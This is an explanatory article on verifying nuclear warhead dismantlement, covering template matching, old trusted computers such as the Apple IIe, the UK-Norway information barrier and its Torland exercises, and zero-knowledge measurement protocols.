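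The parties would therefore have to negotiate a looser limit or add a tolerance to each bin, as TRIS does. They would also need a procedure for items that fail. Chance alone takes a matching item over the limit of 30 about once in a thousand measurements, so a treaty covering 10,000 warheads would produce about ten false alarms. A second measurement would clear nearly all of these, but not a genuine warhead with an unusual composition. Tewell lists how to handle such disputes as an unsolved problem.

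### Why use a computer from the 1980s?

TRIS ran DOS on two PC-type processors, so inspectors would have had to trust both the chips and the operating system. A group at Princeton University, including Kütt and Glaser, tried to improve on this in 2015 with the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX). It used a commercial circuit board called the Red Pitaya, which combines a fast digitiser, a programmable chip and a processor running Linux, so the device needed very few other parts. But the board was far more powerful than the job required, and the designs of its processor and circuits were proprietary.

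Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe home computer for the IBX II, which they described in 2019. The computer's processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with millions in processors from the early 1990s and billions in today's.

The chip's age is a large part of its appeal. To plant a useful back door in it, someone in the 1970s or early 1980s would have had to foresee that physicists would one day use it to check warheads, and to guess how a detector and software that did not yet exist would work. Kütt and Glaser consider this implausible. A modern chip lacks this protection, because a state could order an altered one knowing exactly how it would be used.

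The 6502 is also unusually easy to examine. Enthusiasts have photographed it at high resolution, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica out of individual transistors. The chip's current manufacturer estimates that up to ten billion may exist, so the parties could buy copies from places neither controls.

The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly as many characters as two pages of text, and needs less than 1,500 bytes of extra memory. Experts from both sides could read every instruction in a program that small, so it would be hard to hide a routine that recognised test sources and behaved differently during inspections.

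In 1988, before this device was built, Sastre recommended a "nearly obsolete machine", a copy of an IBM AT, because it probably contained no proprietary information.

### What the IBX II did

Kütt and Glaser connected a standard sodium iodide detector to the Apple IIe through two cards of their own design. One supplies high voltage, and the other turns each pulse into a number. The computer sorts the pulses into 256 channels and later merges these into 12 bins. Welding rods containing thorium surround the detector's crystal and give off gamma rays at a known energy, which the software uses to calibrate the energy scale during each measurement.

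A measurement ends after 262,144 (2¹⁸) counts. At 2,000 counts per second, which Kütt and Glaser expect from a warhead one metre away, this takes two to three minutes. This creates a possible side channel, because a stronger source reaches the total sooner and an inspector with a watch could calculate its count rate. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the device wait until an agreed time to show the result. Sastre had already specified fixed-length measurements for the same reason.

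The stopping rule also means the test compares the shape of two spectra, not their strength. If an item gave off twice as much radiation in the same proportions, the measurement would finish sooner. The welding rods should help reveal such an item, since their steady contribution would make up a smaller share of its counts. TRIS measures for a fixed time, so it compares intensity directly.

Kütt and Glaser made 450 measurements in three sets of 150. In one set, they compared the Apple's spectrum with that of a modern commercial instrument and found the performance essentially identical. In another, they measured two cobalt-60 sources, which stood in for a genuine warhead. In the last, they added a weak caesium-137 source farther from the detector to represent a fake. An arbitrary chi-squared limit of 100 clearly separated the cobalt alone from the cobalt with caesium every time.

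This was an easy test in some respects. The 150 "genuine" measurements seem to be the same ones that the researchers averaged to make the template, so the experiment does not show how well a template would work months later or on another copy of the device. It also used no plutonium. Glaser and colleagues later published results for a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, which Princeton researchers had measured in August 2017 with a sodium iodide detector at the US government's Device Assembly Facility in Nevada. All 100 repeated measurements fell well below the limit of 30. This is good evidence that the method recognises the same object each time, but the researchers did not test a second plutonium object that should have failed.

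### The limits of old electronics

The Apple IIe needs about 50 microseconds to process each gamma ray and cannot register another during that time. At 2,000 counts per second, about one count in ten overlaps with another, and the fraction grows with the count rate. A device this slow would struggle with the neutron counting that AMS/IB used to find plutonium mass. It can handle template matching because comparing 12 bins takes very little computation. A device that followed a large AI training run directly would have to process far more data.

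The two cards are new, so the Apple IIe's age doesn't protect them. They include a commercial power module and a converter chip that an inspector would also have to examine. Kütt and Glaser say that the power module would be easy to replace with separate parts. They considered building a simpler single-purpose computer around the 6502, since an Apple IIe has many components that an inspection doesn't need.

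Manufacturers also still produce the 6502, so an inspector would have to confirm that a chip was made decades ago, or at least that its circuit matches the original. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate X-ray microscopy for this. A home computer in a plastic case is not designed to contain its radio emissions, so the host would probably demand a shielded enclosure before allowing it near a warhead.

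Sandia has stayed with modern electronics. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version with current computing hardware and separate tamper-indicating cases for the red and black sides. The designers turned the circuit boards parallel to the length of the case so that inspectors could X-ray them more easily. X-rays help inspectors check that the boards match the design, but working out what a chip does from an X-ray is much harder for a modern chip than for a 6502.

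### Where the first trusted warhead comes from

Even with simpler electronics, the template has to be stored, and Glaser and colleagues propose punching it into a card. The host privately measures one of its warheads, punches the 12 totals into the card and adds some random data. The inspection device reads the card and displays a hash of the contents, which the inspector writes down. The inspector then picks a warhead from a missile. If that warhead passes, both sides accept the card, and at every later inspection the device must show the same hash before it measures anything.

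This is a hash commitment. The inspector can't work back from the hash to the template, and the host can't change the template without changing the hash. Without the random data, an inspector with a rough idea of the spectrum might try likely combinations until one produced the right hash, since there are only 12 totals and their sum is known.

A card also lets the host disclose the template a little at a time. A mask over the card can leave selected holes visible, for example to show that some bins contain fewer than 8,192 counts. TRIS signs the template as a whole, and the host cannot reveal part of it this way.

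Neither a signature nor a hash can show that the first warhead was genuine. Selecting it at random helps. If a state had put identical dummies on a tenth of its missiles, a single random pick would have a one in ten chance of being a dummy. If the inspector picked three and required them to match each other, the chance that all three were dummies would be about one in a thousand. Kane and colleagues also considered deriving the template from measurements of many stored items that the host declares to be of the same type. That seems weaker, because a warehouse full of identical dummies would also match each other.

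Sandia's Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) can check a complete weapon for a minimum mass of weapon-grade plutonium in about ten minutes. The Energy Department survey suggests also using this attribute test on the randomly chosen items before they become templates, so that the inspector knows they at least contain what a warhead should.

Components are harder, because no missile carries a bare pit for the inspector to choose. To get a trusted template for a pit, the inspector would probably have to follow a genuine warhead to the dismantlement room, check that the room held no other pits before the warhead went in, and measure the pit when it came out. Hosts would find this much more intrusive than a measurement in a bunker.

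### Templates or attributes?

Templates are much better than attribute tests at catching substitutes. The 600-gram plutonium ball that could pass all six AMS/IB tests should fail against the template of a four-kilogram core, because its radiation would differ in both strength and spectral shape. Each warhead type has its own template, so the limits can be much tighter. Template systems can also use simpler detectors and finish in minutes, whereas attribute systems may need hours.

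A gamma-ray match is not conclusive. Dense metal absorbs most of the gamma rays from deep inside a core, so the spectrum mainly reflects the outer few millimetres, and a shell of plutonium around another heavy metal might produce a convincing match. Uranium-235 is also hard to detect because other materials in the weapon easily absorb its weak gamma rays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Nuclear Material Identification System can use an outside source to trigger fission in the weapon, which produces a stronger signal. Yan and Glaser report that the system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test, but had apparently never been combined with an information barrier.

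The main drawback of template matching is that it depends on a stored secret. The template must stay intact and secret for as long as the treaty needs it. Inspectors must also never be able to test objects of their own choosing. If an object they had built passed, they would know that its spectrum closely resembled the warhead's, and they could use a series of such objects to reconstruct the template.

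Yan and Glaser explain that American research shifted from templates to attributes in the 1990s, partly because the United States and Russia had not resolved how sensitive the templates were and partly because they needed a method for the Mayak store. They describe a broad consensus that templates suit an agreement covering many items of the same type, while attributes suit a mixture of items with similar features. Kane and colleagues recommended using both, with a quick attribute check for some items and a template comparison for others, especially where a result looked wrong.

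## The barrier Britain and Norway designed together

Laboratories belonging to states with nuclear weapons built all the earlier barriers. States without nuclear weapons also want to know whether warheads really disappear, and a future treaty might give their inspectors a role. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to design an information barrier together. According to the two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had never before tried to collaborate in this field.

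### Why Norway took part

In 2005 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met to review it but could not agree on a final document, partly because many thought the nuclear powers had lost interest in disarming. At that meeting Britain offered to work with other governments on ways to verify that warheads had been dismantled. Norway accepted, and its experts began by reviewing the research Britain had done alone.

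Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010) summarise that review in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. They worked for VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation in London that observed the whole project. The Norwegian reviewers pointed out that government scientists in nuclear states had done most of the work on information barriers and had published little of it, so other states might distrust the results even if the technology worked. The reviewers wanted states without nuclear weapons to join the development early, and they preferred simple, familiar equipment that inspectors could take apart completely. They also wanted a barrier to detect both imitation warheads and real warheads from which the host had removed some of the plutonium or uranium before the measurement.

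### What the treaty ruled out

Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear states to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them, and Article II forbids those states to seek or receive such help. American and Russian engineers had also kept secrets from each other, but both already knew what radiation a detector picks up from a nuclear weapon. Britain could not share that information with the Norwegian engineers, who did not already have it.

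The two countries therefore built their first barrier to recognise cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope used in industry and medicine. Its gamma rays have well-known energies, so the engineers could discuss every detail of the measurement openly. The device still needed the same main parts as a barrier for plutonium: a detector, a program that looks for gamma rays at particular energies, and two lights. Cobalt-60 was easier to recognise, though, because it gives off two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, while plutonium gives off many weaker ones, some close together.

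Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) built one copy of the joint design, and two Norwegian institutes built another. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made from off-the-shelf parts. A green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted its data.

The engineers divided the electronics into modules so that the inspector could ask the host to swap any of them before a measurement and then examine the ones removed. After the measurement, the inspector could check every module except the one that had processed the data. The problem of who gets to open the device last therefore remained for only one circuit board instead of the whole machine.

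Cliff and colleagues noticed that the design did not protect the link between the detector and the electronic unit. The detector receives the full spectrum, so someone with access to that link could copy or change the data before they reached the barrier.

### From cobalt to plutonium

The second prototype tested whether plutonium was weapon-grade by measuring the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and comparing it with an agreed minimum. The American system at Los Alamos had used the inverse ratio, so its maximum of 0.1 would correspond to a minimum of 10 here.

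In *Vintage Verification* (2017), Kütt and Glaser report that the data were processed by an ATmega2560, an 8-bit chip that runs at 16 megahertz with no general-purpose operating system. It is much simpler than a modern computer processor, but manufacturers still make it, so age does not protect it as it does the chip in an Apple IIe. They also report that the electronics consisted of four boards, one digital, one analogue and two for power. The project published the software and circuit diagrams on its website. Kütt and Glaser praise the documentation and the interface, which let the host and the inspector follow each step of a measurement as it happened.

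The engineers wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a program called a compiler must translate it into instructions for the chip, so an inspector who trusts the Ada text must also trust the compiler. Assembly code corresponds closely to the chip's own instructions but takes much longer to read. The team wanted to learn which version would be easier to authenticate, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). Both versions perform the same calculation, so running them on the same data could also expose a mistake in either one.

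In autumn 2012 the team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, were present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of isotopic ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested the new method on internationally recognised reference samples.

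These laboratory tests measured how often the device wrongly passed or failed an item, but the two governments thought it harder to say what a pass would mean when the inspector did not know the true ratio. Suppose, as an invented example, that the device passes 95 percent of weapon-grade items and wrongly passes 5 percent of the others. An inspector who thinks the host is equally likely to present either kind should be 95 percent confident after a green light that the plutonium is weapon-grade. An inspector who suspects that nine items in ten are substitutes should be only about 68 percent confident. The error rates also depend on the item, so a host that wanted to cheat could choose plutonium just below the limit, which the device would pass almost half the time because of measurement error.

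In 2010 the two countries hoped to add a test for minimum mass, because the ratio does not indicate quantity. They noted that a device can test only what the host has declared, so the host would first have to be willing to declare a minimum. Their 2015 paper described the ratio test alone and called the device a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

### Drawing one device from many

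Joint design lets each side understand the device, but it doesn't prove that the copy beside the warhead matches the design. The parties need a further procedure for that.

First they write a joint specification. In their 2015 paper, Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that it define which data the device collects, how it analyses them, and every aspect of the hardware and software. Geelhood (2001) also recommends complete documentation, parts laid out so that people can examine them, no unnecessary functions, and identical modules throughout.

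Next the parties build several identical copies, and the host certifies them all. The inspector then randomly picks one to measure the warhead and others to dismantle. The host can permanently keep the copy that measures the warhead, because the inspector examines the dismantled copies instead.

If the host rigs one of *n* copies and the inspector opens *k* of them at random, the chance of finding the rigged one is *k*/*n*. With 20 copies and 10 opened, that is one in two. A rigged copy that the inspector misses will most likely sit unused on a shelf.

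A host could also rig several. If it rigs *r* copies, the chance that the inspector uses a rigged one and opens only clean ones is

(*r*/*n*) × C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n* − 1, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The first part is the chance of using a rigged copy, and the second is the chance that all *k* opened copies then come from the *n* − *r* clean ones. For 20 copies, the host's best choice depends on how many the inspector opens.

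| Copies opened | Chance of finding a single rigged copy | Best number for the host to rig | Chance that the cheating then works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 10% | 6 or 7 | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 3 | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 5% |

Opening only one copy is a poor safeguard, because a host that rigs half of them has a better than one in four chance of success. With only two copies, one to use and one to open, rigging one would work half the time. Repeated inspections help the inspector. If the parties made a fresh set of 20 for each inspection and the inspector always opened 10, a host that rigged one copy in every set would have a one in sixteen chance of avoiding discovery through four inspections.

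All of this assumes that a rigged copy differs from the others. If every copy has the same flaw, the inspector could open all 20 and find nothing wrong, because each would match the design and the rest of the set. The manufacturer might have altered the whole batch of processors, or a compiler might add something to every program it translates. The flaw might also be an honest mistake in the agreed method.

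The British–Norwegian device may have weaknesses that every copy would share, because they are in the calculation. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, re-analysed gamma-ray data that the project had collected from plutonium samples. Their preliminary results showed some discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks in a spectrum, and they thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also examined how other radioactive sources, placed to deceive the device, might spoil its results. They could look for these weaknesses because the project had published its algorithm, which is a good argument for publishing. More recently, Syed, Husviet and colleagues, in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, used the method to determine the same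 ratio in spent reactor fuel, which is a hard test because the fuel's other radioactive products give off intense gamma rays.

The parties also have to keep the chosen copy in sight, or under seals both can recognise, until the measurement and between inspections. They could avoid storing it by making a fresh set for each inspection, but the host would then have to certify every new copy.

### Torland and Luvania

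The two countries tried their first barrier in an exercise on managed access, the procedures by which a host lets people without security clearance into a sensitive site. In the fictional scenario, the Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear power, had declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, and it invited the Republic of Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to check the dismantlement of one.

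Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, so British experts never had to answer questions about a weapons site. This reduced the risk that they would disclose real weapons information. The teams worked at a Norwegian nuclear site set up as Torland's "atomic weapons laboratory", and the mock bomb contained a cobalt-60 source instead of a plutonium pit.

In December 2008 the Luvanian inspectors toured the site and negotiated what they could do there. They asked to measure the bomb with the barrier before it went into a container, to be sure what the container held. Torland refused because it suspected they wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape. The inspectors admitted that this was one of their reasons.

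The main visit took place in June 2009 and lasted several days. Each morning the two teams met at an office in a low-security area, where the inspectors could use their own computers. To enter the high-security area, the inspectors showed identification, handed over phones and watches, notionally changed into clothes that Torland supplied, and passed a metal detector. Escorts went with them, and covers hid anything sensitive. The inspectors wrote on numbered notepads with Torland's pens, and Torland read the notes before releasing them.

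Because the inspectors could not watch the warhead being taken apart, they checked the room for radioactive material with gamma-ray and neutron monitors, sealed it, and then monitored every person and container that entered or left. At each stage of dismantlement, the host brought out one container that it said held the pit. That container was checked using the information barrier. All the others were checked with ordinary detectors, since measuring a container that should hold nothing radioactive would reveal no secrets. Afterwards the inspectors searched the room again.

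Torland, the host, supplied the seals and could have kept duplicates, so the inspectors stuck glitter to each one with adhesive and photographed the random pattern. Later they photographed it again and switched quickly between the two pictures on a screen, so that any change would seem to jump.

Much of this worked, but Torland had too few people. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could take measurements unsupervised. The agreement said that Torland's staff would make every measurement, but Cliff and colleagues report that, after a misunderstanding, the inspectors made all of them. *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), by NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that took part, includes a photograph of a host representative operating the barrier while an inspector watches, so Torland's staff probably made some of the measurements. The lapse was still serious, because controlling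 the instruments was one of the host's main protections.

Some of the seals also peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors never sealed the vehicles to their own satisfaction. When an employee who had not been briefed pulled on a sealed door, the inspectors relied on imaginary camera footage to establish what had happened. The covers that hid the dismantling tools could also have hidden a shielded box for removing plutonium.

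Even so, Luvania reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. The barrier had given the expected result all four times. But the planners had not asked Torland to cheat, so the exercise could not show whether the inspectors would have caught it. The two sides also only pretended to certify and authenticate the equipment. And nothing they did could prove that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place, because the barrier could show only that a container held cobalt, and the documents Torland supplied were easy to forge.

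### A less helpful host

Britain and Norway held a second exercise in December 2010, this time at an AWE site with Britain playing Torland and Norway playing Luvania. The planners wanted to see how security and safety rules would affect inspectors. They told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything.

The inspectors expected floor plans and detailed briefings, but Torland gave them neither. It let in four people at a time for 75 minutes, citing explosives and radiation rules, though it also had a security reason for keeping visits short. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes covered only the room where the container stood, but Torland meant the whole building, so they spent much of the time changing into and out of protective clothing. They left without finding out how someone might smuggle material away, and NORSAR describes their confidence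 as low.

The exercise included a random draw of seals, though not of information barriers. The inspectors picked two sets from a selection of an agreed type that Torland presented. They took one set away and destroyed it in testing. The other went into a clear plastic bag, which the host carried in the inspectors' view until Torland's staff fixed the seals to the container. The draw worked, but both sides lost sight of the bag at points on the way. In a real inspection, the host could have switched the seals then, and testing the first set would have given the inspectors no evidence about the seals on the container. An information barrier is bulkier than a bag of seals and would have to pass through the same checks.

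### How inspectors become confident

The inspectors reported high confidence in 2009 and low confidence in 2010, although neither team had to detect any cheating. The difference arose partly because Torland gave the second team much less information. Relations between hosts and inspectors had also grown friendlier over the week of the 2009 exercise, and Cliff and colleagues attribute that year's verdict partly to the host's cooperative manner, which a host that meant to cheat could also adopt.

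Norway and the United Kingdom raised the matter with twelve states without nuclear weapons at a workshop in London in December 2011, with American specialists present. In its report on the workshop (2012), the UK-Norway Initiative phrased the question as "how much confidence is enough?" The delegates agreed that inspectors could never be completely certain, and no one had a way to measure how sure the inspectors were.

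Researchers at King's College London then worked with the two governments to study the question. They defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about the other party's motives. Either can exist without the other. An inspector might trust a friendly host but have no means of detecting a lie, or distrust a rival but still be sure of noticing one. The 2015 paper concludes that a verification system should produce high confidence regardless of how much the parties trust each other. It also warns that people may confuse trust and confidence.

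The researchers began running exercises for students in Norway in 2013 and had held six by April 2015. The students came from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They attended lectures and then played out inspections under a treaty with fixed rules, so that confusion about the rules would not affect the results. The researchers controlled the technical information players received and the human factors that might affect trust, and observed how each influenced the inspectors' overall assessment. They collected answers during play and through questionnaires, interviews and focus groups.

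This was a better way to separate the two effects than comparing 2009 with 2010, because the site, the teams and the instructions had all changed between those years. But students are not professional inspectors, who would have support from their own intelligence services and more to lose from a wrong answer. In April 2015 the researchers were still analysing the data, and the two governments said that King's would publish the results.

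### Larger exercises

By then other countries were starting similar work. The United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, had launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014, and more than 25 countries have since taken part. Britain and Norway also joined Sweden and the United States in a group called the Quad, which held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a British air force base, in 2017. Under the International Partnership, France and Germany organised the NuDiVe exercise at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and repeated it in 2022. Like the Torland exercises, these used mock weapons.

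Involving more countries makes a result more credible to the rest of the world but complicates the random draw. If five inspecting states each wanted to take ten copies of a device home, the host would have to build and certify at least 51.

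## Warhead measurements that never record the secret

Every information barrier from Los Alamos to Dounreay recorded a secret measurement and then relied on electronics to hide it, so the inspector could never fully examine the device that gave the result. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, instead proposed a detector that, after the measurement, holds only a number both sides knew beforehand.

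### A game with marbles

The idea comes from cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the inspector that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explained it with a game, which Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* (2014) describes.

Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without revealing it. Suppose each cup holds 30. Out of Bob's sight, she puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, pours them in and counts 100 marbles in each. He would have counted 100 whatever number the cups shared, so he learns nothing about it.

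Now suppose Alice is lying, and the cups hold 30 and 20. She can put 70 marbles in one bucket and 80 in the other and hope that Bob pairs them so that both totals are 100. He will do so half the time. Otherwise he counts 110 and 90 and knows that she lied. If they play five rounds and Bob picks the pairing at random each time, she has a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding detection.

The game works only if Alice fills the buckets before Bob chooses and cannot guess his choice. If he catches her cheating, he also learns that the cups differ by ten marbles, which is part of her secret.

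### Bubbles in place of marbles

In a warhead inspection, a generator would fire fast neutrons through a closed container at a grid of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the counts would form a radiograph, a shadow image of the interior, which the host could never let an inspector see.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid kept above its boiling point. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a bubble, which remains and can be counted. The tubes have no electronics and do not respond to gamma rays. New bubbles add to any already present, so the host can preload a tube by exposing it to neutrons before the inspection, much as Alice fills her buckets.

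The parties start by agreeing on a public total, the number of bubbles a detector would record with nothing in the beam. In this example it is 5,000, the figure Glaser (2015) gives for his group's simulations, and the other numbers are invented. The host knows from private measurements that a detector in one position would record 3,200 bubbles behind a genuine warhead, so it preloads that detector with 1,800. It does the same for every position, with a different preload for each. Because the preloads are as secret as the warhead design, the host covers the tubes so that nobody can count the bubbles early.

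The host brings out a reference warhead and the item to be checked, each in a closed container, along with two sets of preloaded detectors. The inspector decides which set goes behind which container. Each side monitors the beam with its own instrument to check that both items receive the agreed number of neutrons. A genuine warhead adds about 3,200 bubbles to the 1,800, and all the other detectors also finish near 5,000, however dense the part of the warhead in front of them.

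The inspector can then test the detectors, because they contain only the public number. Applying pressure for about ten minutes turns the bubbles back into droplets, and the inspector can expose the tubes again to check that they work. This largely settles the old dispute over who opens the equipment last. The inspector still must not measure how radioactive the tubes have become, since that could reveal how many neutrons reached them.

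The random variation in the counts could reveal the secret even if the totals don't. By the square-root rule used in template matching, the final counts should vary by about 71 around 5,000. If the host could put exactly 1,800 bubbles in each tube, the only variation would come from the exposure behind the warhead, and it would be about 57. An inspector with enough readings could measure that spread, square it and recover the secret 3,200. The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too, which adds its own variation of about 42 and brings the combined spread up to 71. Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, define a proof as perfectly zero-knowledge if every object that satisfies the claim gives results with the same probability distribution, so the inspector could have generated such results without the inspection.

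### Catching a substitute

Suppose the host presents a substitute that lets more neutrons through, so the same detector records 3,500 bubbles behind it. The host might preload the detector honestly, or use a preload of 1,500 to suit the substitute.

| Item | Bubbles it adds | Total with a preload of 1,800 | Total with a preload of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference warhead | 3,200 | 5,000 | 4,700 |
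| Substitute | 3,500 | 5,300 | 5,000 |

An error of 300 is more than four times the normal spread and would occur by chance only about once in 45,000 readings. A cheating host would therefore bring one set of each kind and hope that the inspector matched them correctly. As with the marbles, that works half the time in one round and about 3 percent of the time over five.

The host could also compromise by putting 1,650 in both detectors, so that the inspector's choice made no difference. The reference warhead would then finish at 4,850 and the substitute at 5,150, each off by about twice the normal spread. One detector might not reveal this, but the errors would add up over many detectors and repeated exposures. Random choice is useful only if the measurement is also sensitive enough to detect such errors.

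Inspectors would probably check warheads in batches. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the odds for *n* items, one of which is the trusted reference. If the host has replaced all the others, it needs the inspector to give the one honest set of detectors to the reference, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise it has to hope that the test misses a mismatch, with probability β at most. Its overall chance of escaping is therefore no more than

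1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

For ten items and β = 0.1, this is 19 percent. Philippe and colleagues thought that might be enough to deter a host. A second round with fresh detectors would bring the figure below 4 percent.

The group's early evidence came from simulations. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston modelled a ball 19 centimetres across, made of nested shells that included 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, and then replaced the tungsten with lead. With a public total of 1,000 and a threshold that failed 5 percent of genuine items, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to keep the chance of passing the lead version below 1 percent.

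### The Princeton experiment

In 2016 Philippe and colleagues in the Princeton group reported a test with real neutrons. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern under an aluminium hood, to represent the parts of a warhead in a container. They placed seven bubble detectors in a row behind it, about 110 centimetres from the neutron source. For each item, they added up ten exposures of about four minutes each to reach a public total of 1,191.

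They scored each item with a chi-squared statistic, as in template matching. A genuine item should score about 7, one for each detector.

| Pattern under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453.35 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
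| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 1.3% |

The matching pattern gave an ordinary result, and three of the altered patterns were clearly detected. The aluminium cube was marginal. A limit strict enough to reject it would also reject about one genuine item in 77, so Philippe and colleagues suggested repeating the test or using a tighter criterion.

The objects contained no nuclear material, and the beam had one energy and passed through them at one angle. The researchers measured every altered pattern with detectors preloaded for the reference, so the experiment tested the measurement but not the inspector's random choice. The noise also contained a little information, because the researchers' radiograph of the reference was a limited sample and its errors would carry over into every preload made from it. Unless a host measured the reference for much longer, those errors could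 gradually reveal something as inspectors checked many warheads.

### A secret mixed into a foil

Fast neutrons are poor at distinguishing isotopes, so a host might replace weapon-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium of the same shape and change the counts very little. The Princeton researchers proposed adding neutrons of other energies. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT instead described a method using a signal that depends on isotopes.

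The MIT method sends a beam of high-energy X-rays through the warhead. The nuclei of each isotope absorb X-rays at a few exact energies and re-emit them in all directions, a process called nuclear resonance fluorescence. If the warhead contains uranium-238, fewer X-rays at uranium-238's energies come out the other side. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. Detectors shielded from the warhead record how brightly the foil glows at each energy.

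The height of a peak in that spectrum depends on both the warhead and the foil. In an invented example, a peak of 600 counts could come from a foil that would give 1,000 counts on its own, behind a warhead that lets 60 percent through, or from a thicker foil that would give 1,500, behind a warhead that lets 40 percent through. The inspector cannot tell which. But if a substitute with none of the isotope replaces the warhead and the foil stays the same, the peak will rise, from 600 to 1,000 in the first case. Ordinary electronics can record the spectrum because the foil scrambles it before it reaches a detector. The inspector must never measure the foil without a warhead in front of it, since dividing one reading by the other would undo the scrambling.

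Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tried this with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosive. Their hoaxes replaced all or half of the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. They reported that the method could tell genuine objects from hoaxes with high confidence in realistic measurement times. They acknowledged that it is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the scrambled spectrum and not just a pass or a fail. The host can add more unknown plates to the beam, and use a new foil for each angle so that the inspector always has more unknowns than measurements.

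A later MIT version uses slow neutrons, which nuclei also absorb at energies particular to each isotope. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, represented a plutonium core with a cylinder of 90 percent molybdenum and 10 percent tungsten, and put a secret filter between it and the detector. Measurements of about five minutes per object clearly distinguished this cylinder from ones with the wrong proportions of the two metals. A box with the same thickness of each metal along the beam matched the cylinder from the front, but not when the researchers turned both objects by 45 or 90 degrees. An inspector would therefore need to choose the angles at random, so that the host could not pass off a fake built to match from only one angle.

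Slow neutrons barely get through explosive. Engel and Danagoulian estimate that 6.5 centimetres of it would cut the beam about a thousandfold, so their method suits bare plutonium cores. Inspectors would have to follow each warhead through dismantlement before they could measure its core.

### Sandia's rotating mask

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories objected that preloading keeps the inspector away from the detectors when tampering matters most. Their alternative, CONFIDANTE, has no preload. According to R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017), an article that Sandia wrote, a single neutron detector sits inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of openings on one half and the inverse pattern on the other. When two identical objects stand on opposite sides, one object's signal rises exactly as the other's falls, so the detector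 counts at a constant rate. The inspector can operate the detector and watch the data live.

In a test at Livermore, the rate stayed constant for two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide and varied for two different objects. The test used real plutonium, which neither Princeton nor MIT had used, but the article gives no measurement time. Vavrek and colleagues point out that Sandia had not yet shown that its method could reject a different neutron source of similar shape and strength.

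In another Sandia project, Padilla's *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* describes a device that scores each gamma ray as it arrives. The device adds one for an energy typical of the expected isotopes, subtracts one for an energy typical of unwanted ones, and ignores the rest, so it never builds up a spectrum. Padilla reported more than 80 percent accuracy with barium-133 and radium-226, which is too low for a treaty. The running score would also grow with the strength of the source, so the host would probably still want to hide the score.

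### What a failed test reveals

In September 2014 Sandia held a one-day exercise to look for weaknesses in the Princeton proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, found that even an honest host could reveal secrets if something went wrong. If the neutron generator failed to start, the detector in the earlier example would show only its preload of 1,800. The inspector could then get the secret number by subtracting this from 5,000.

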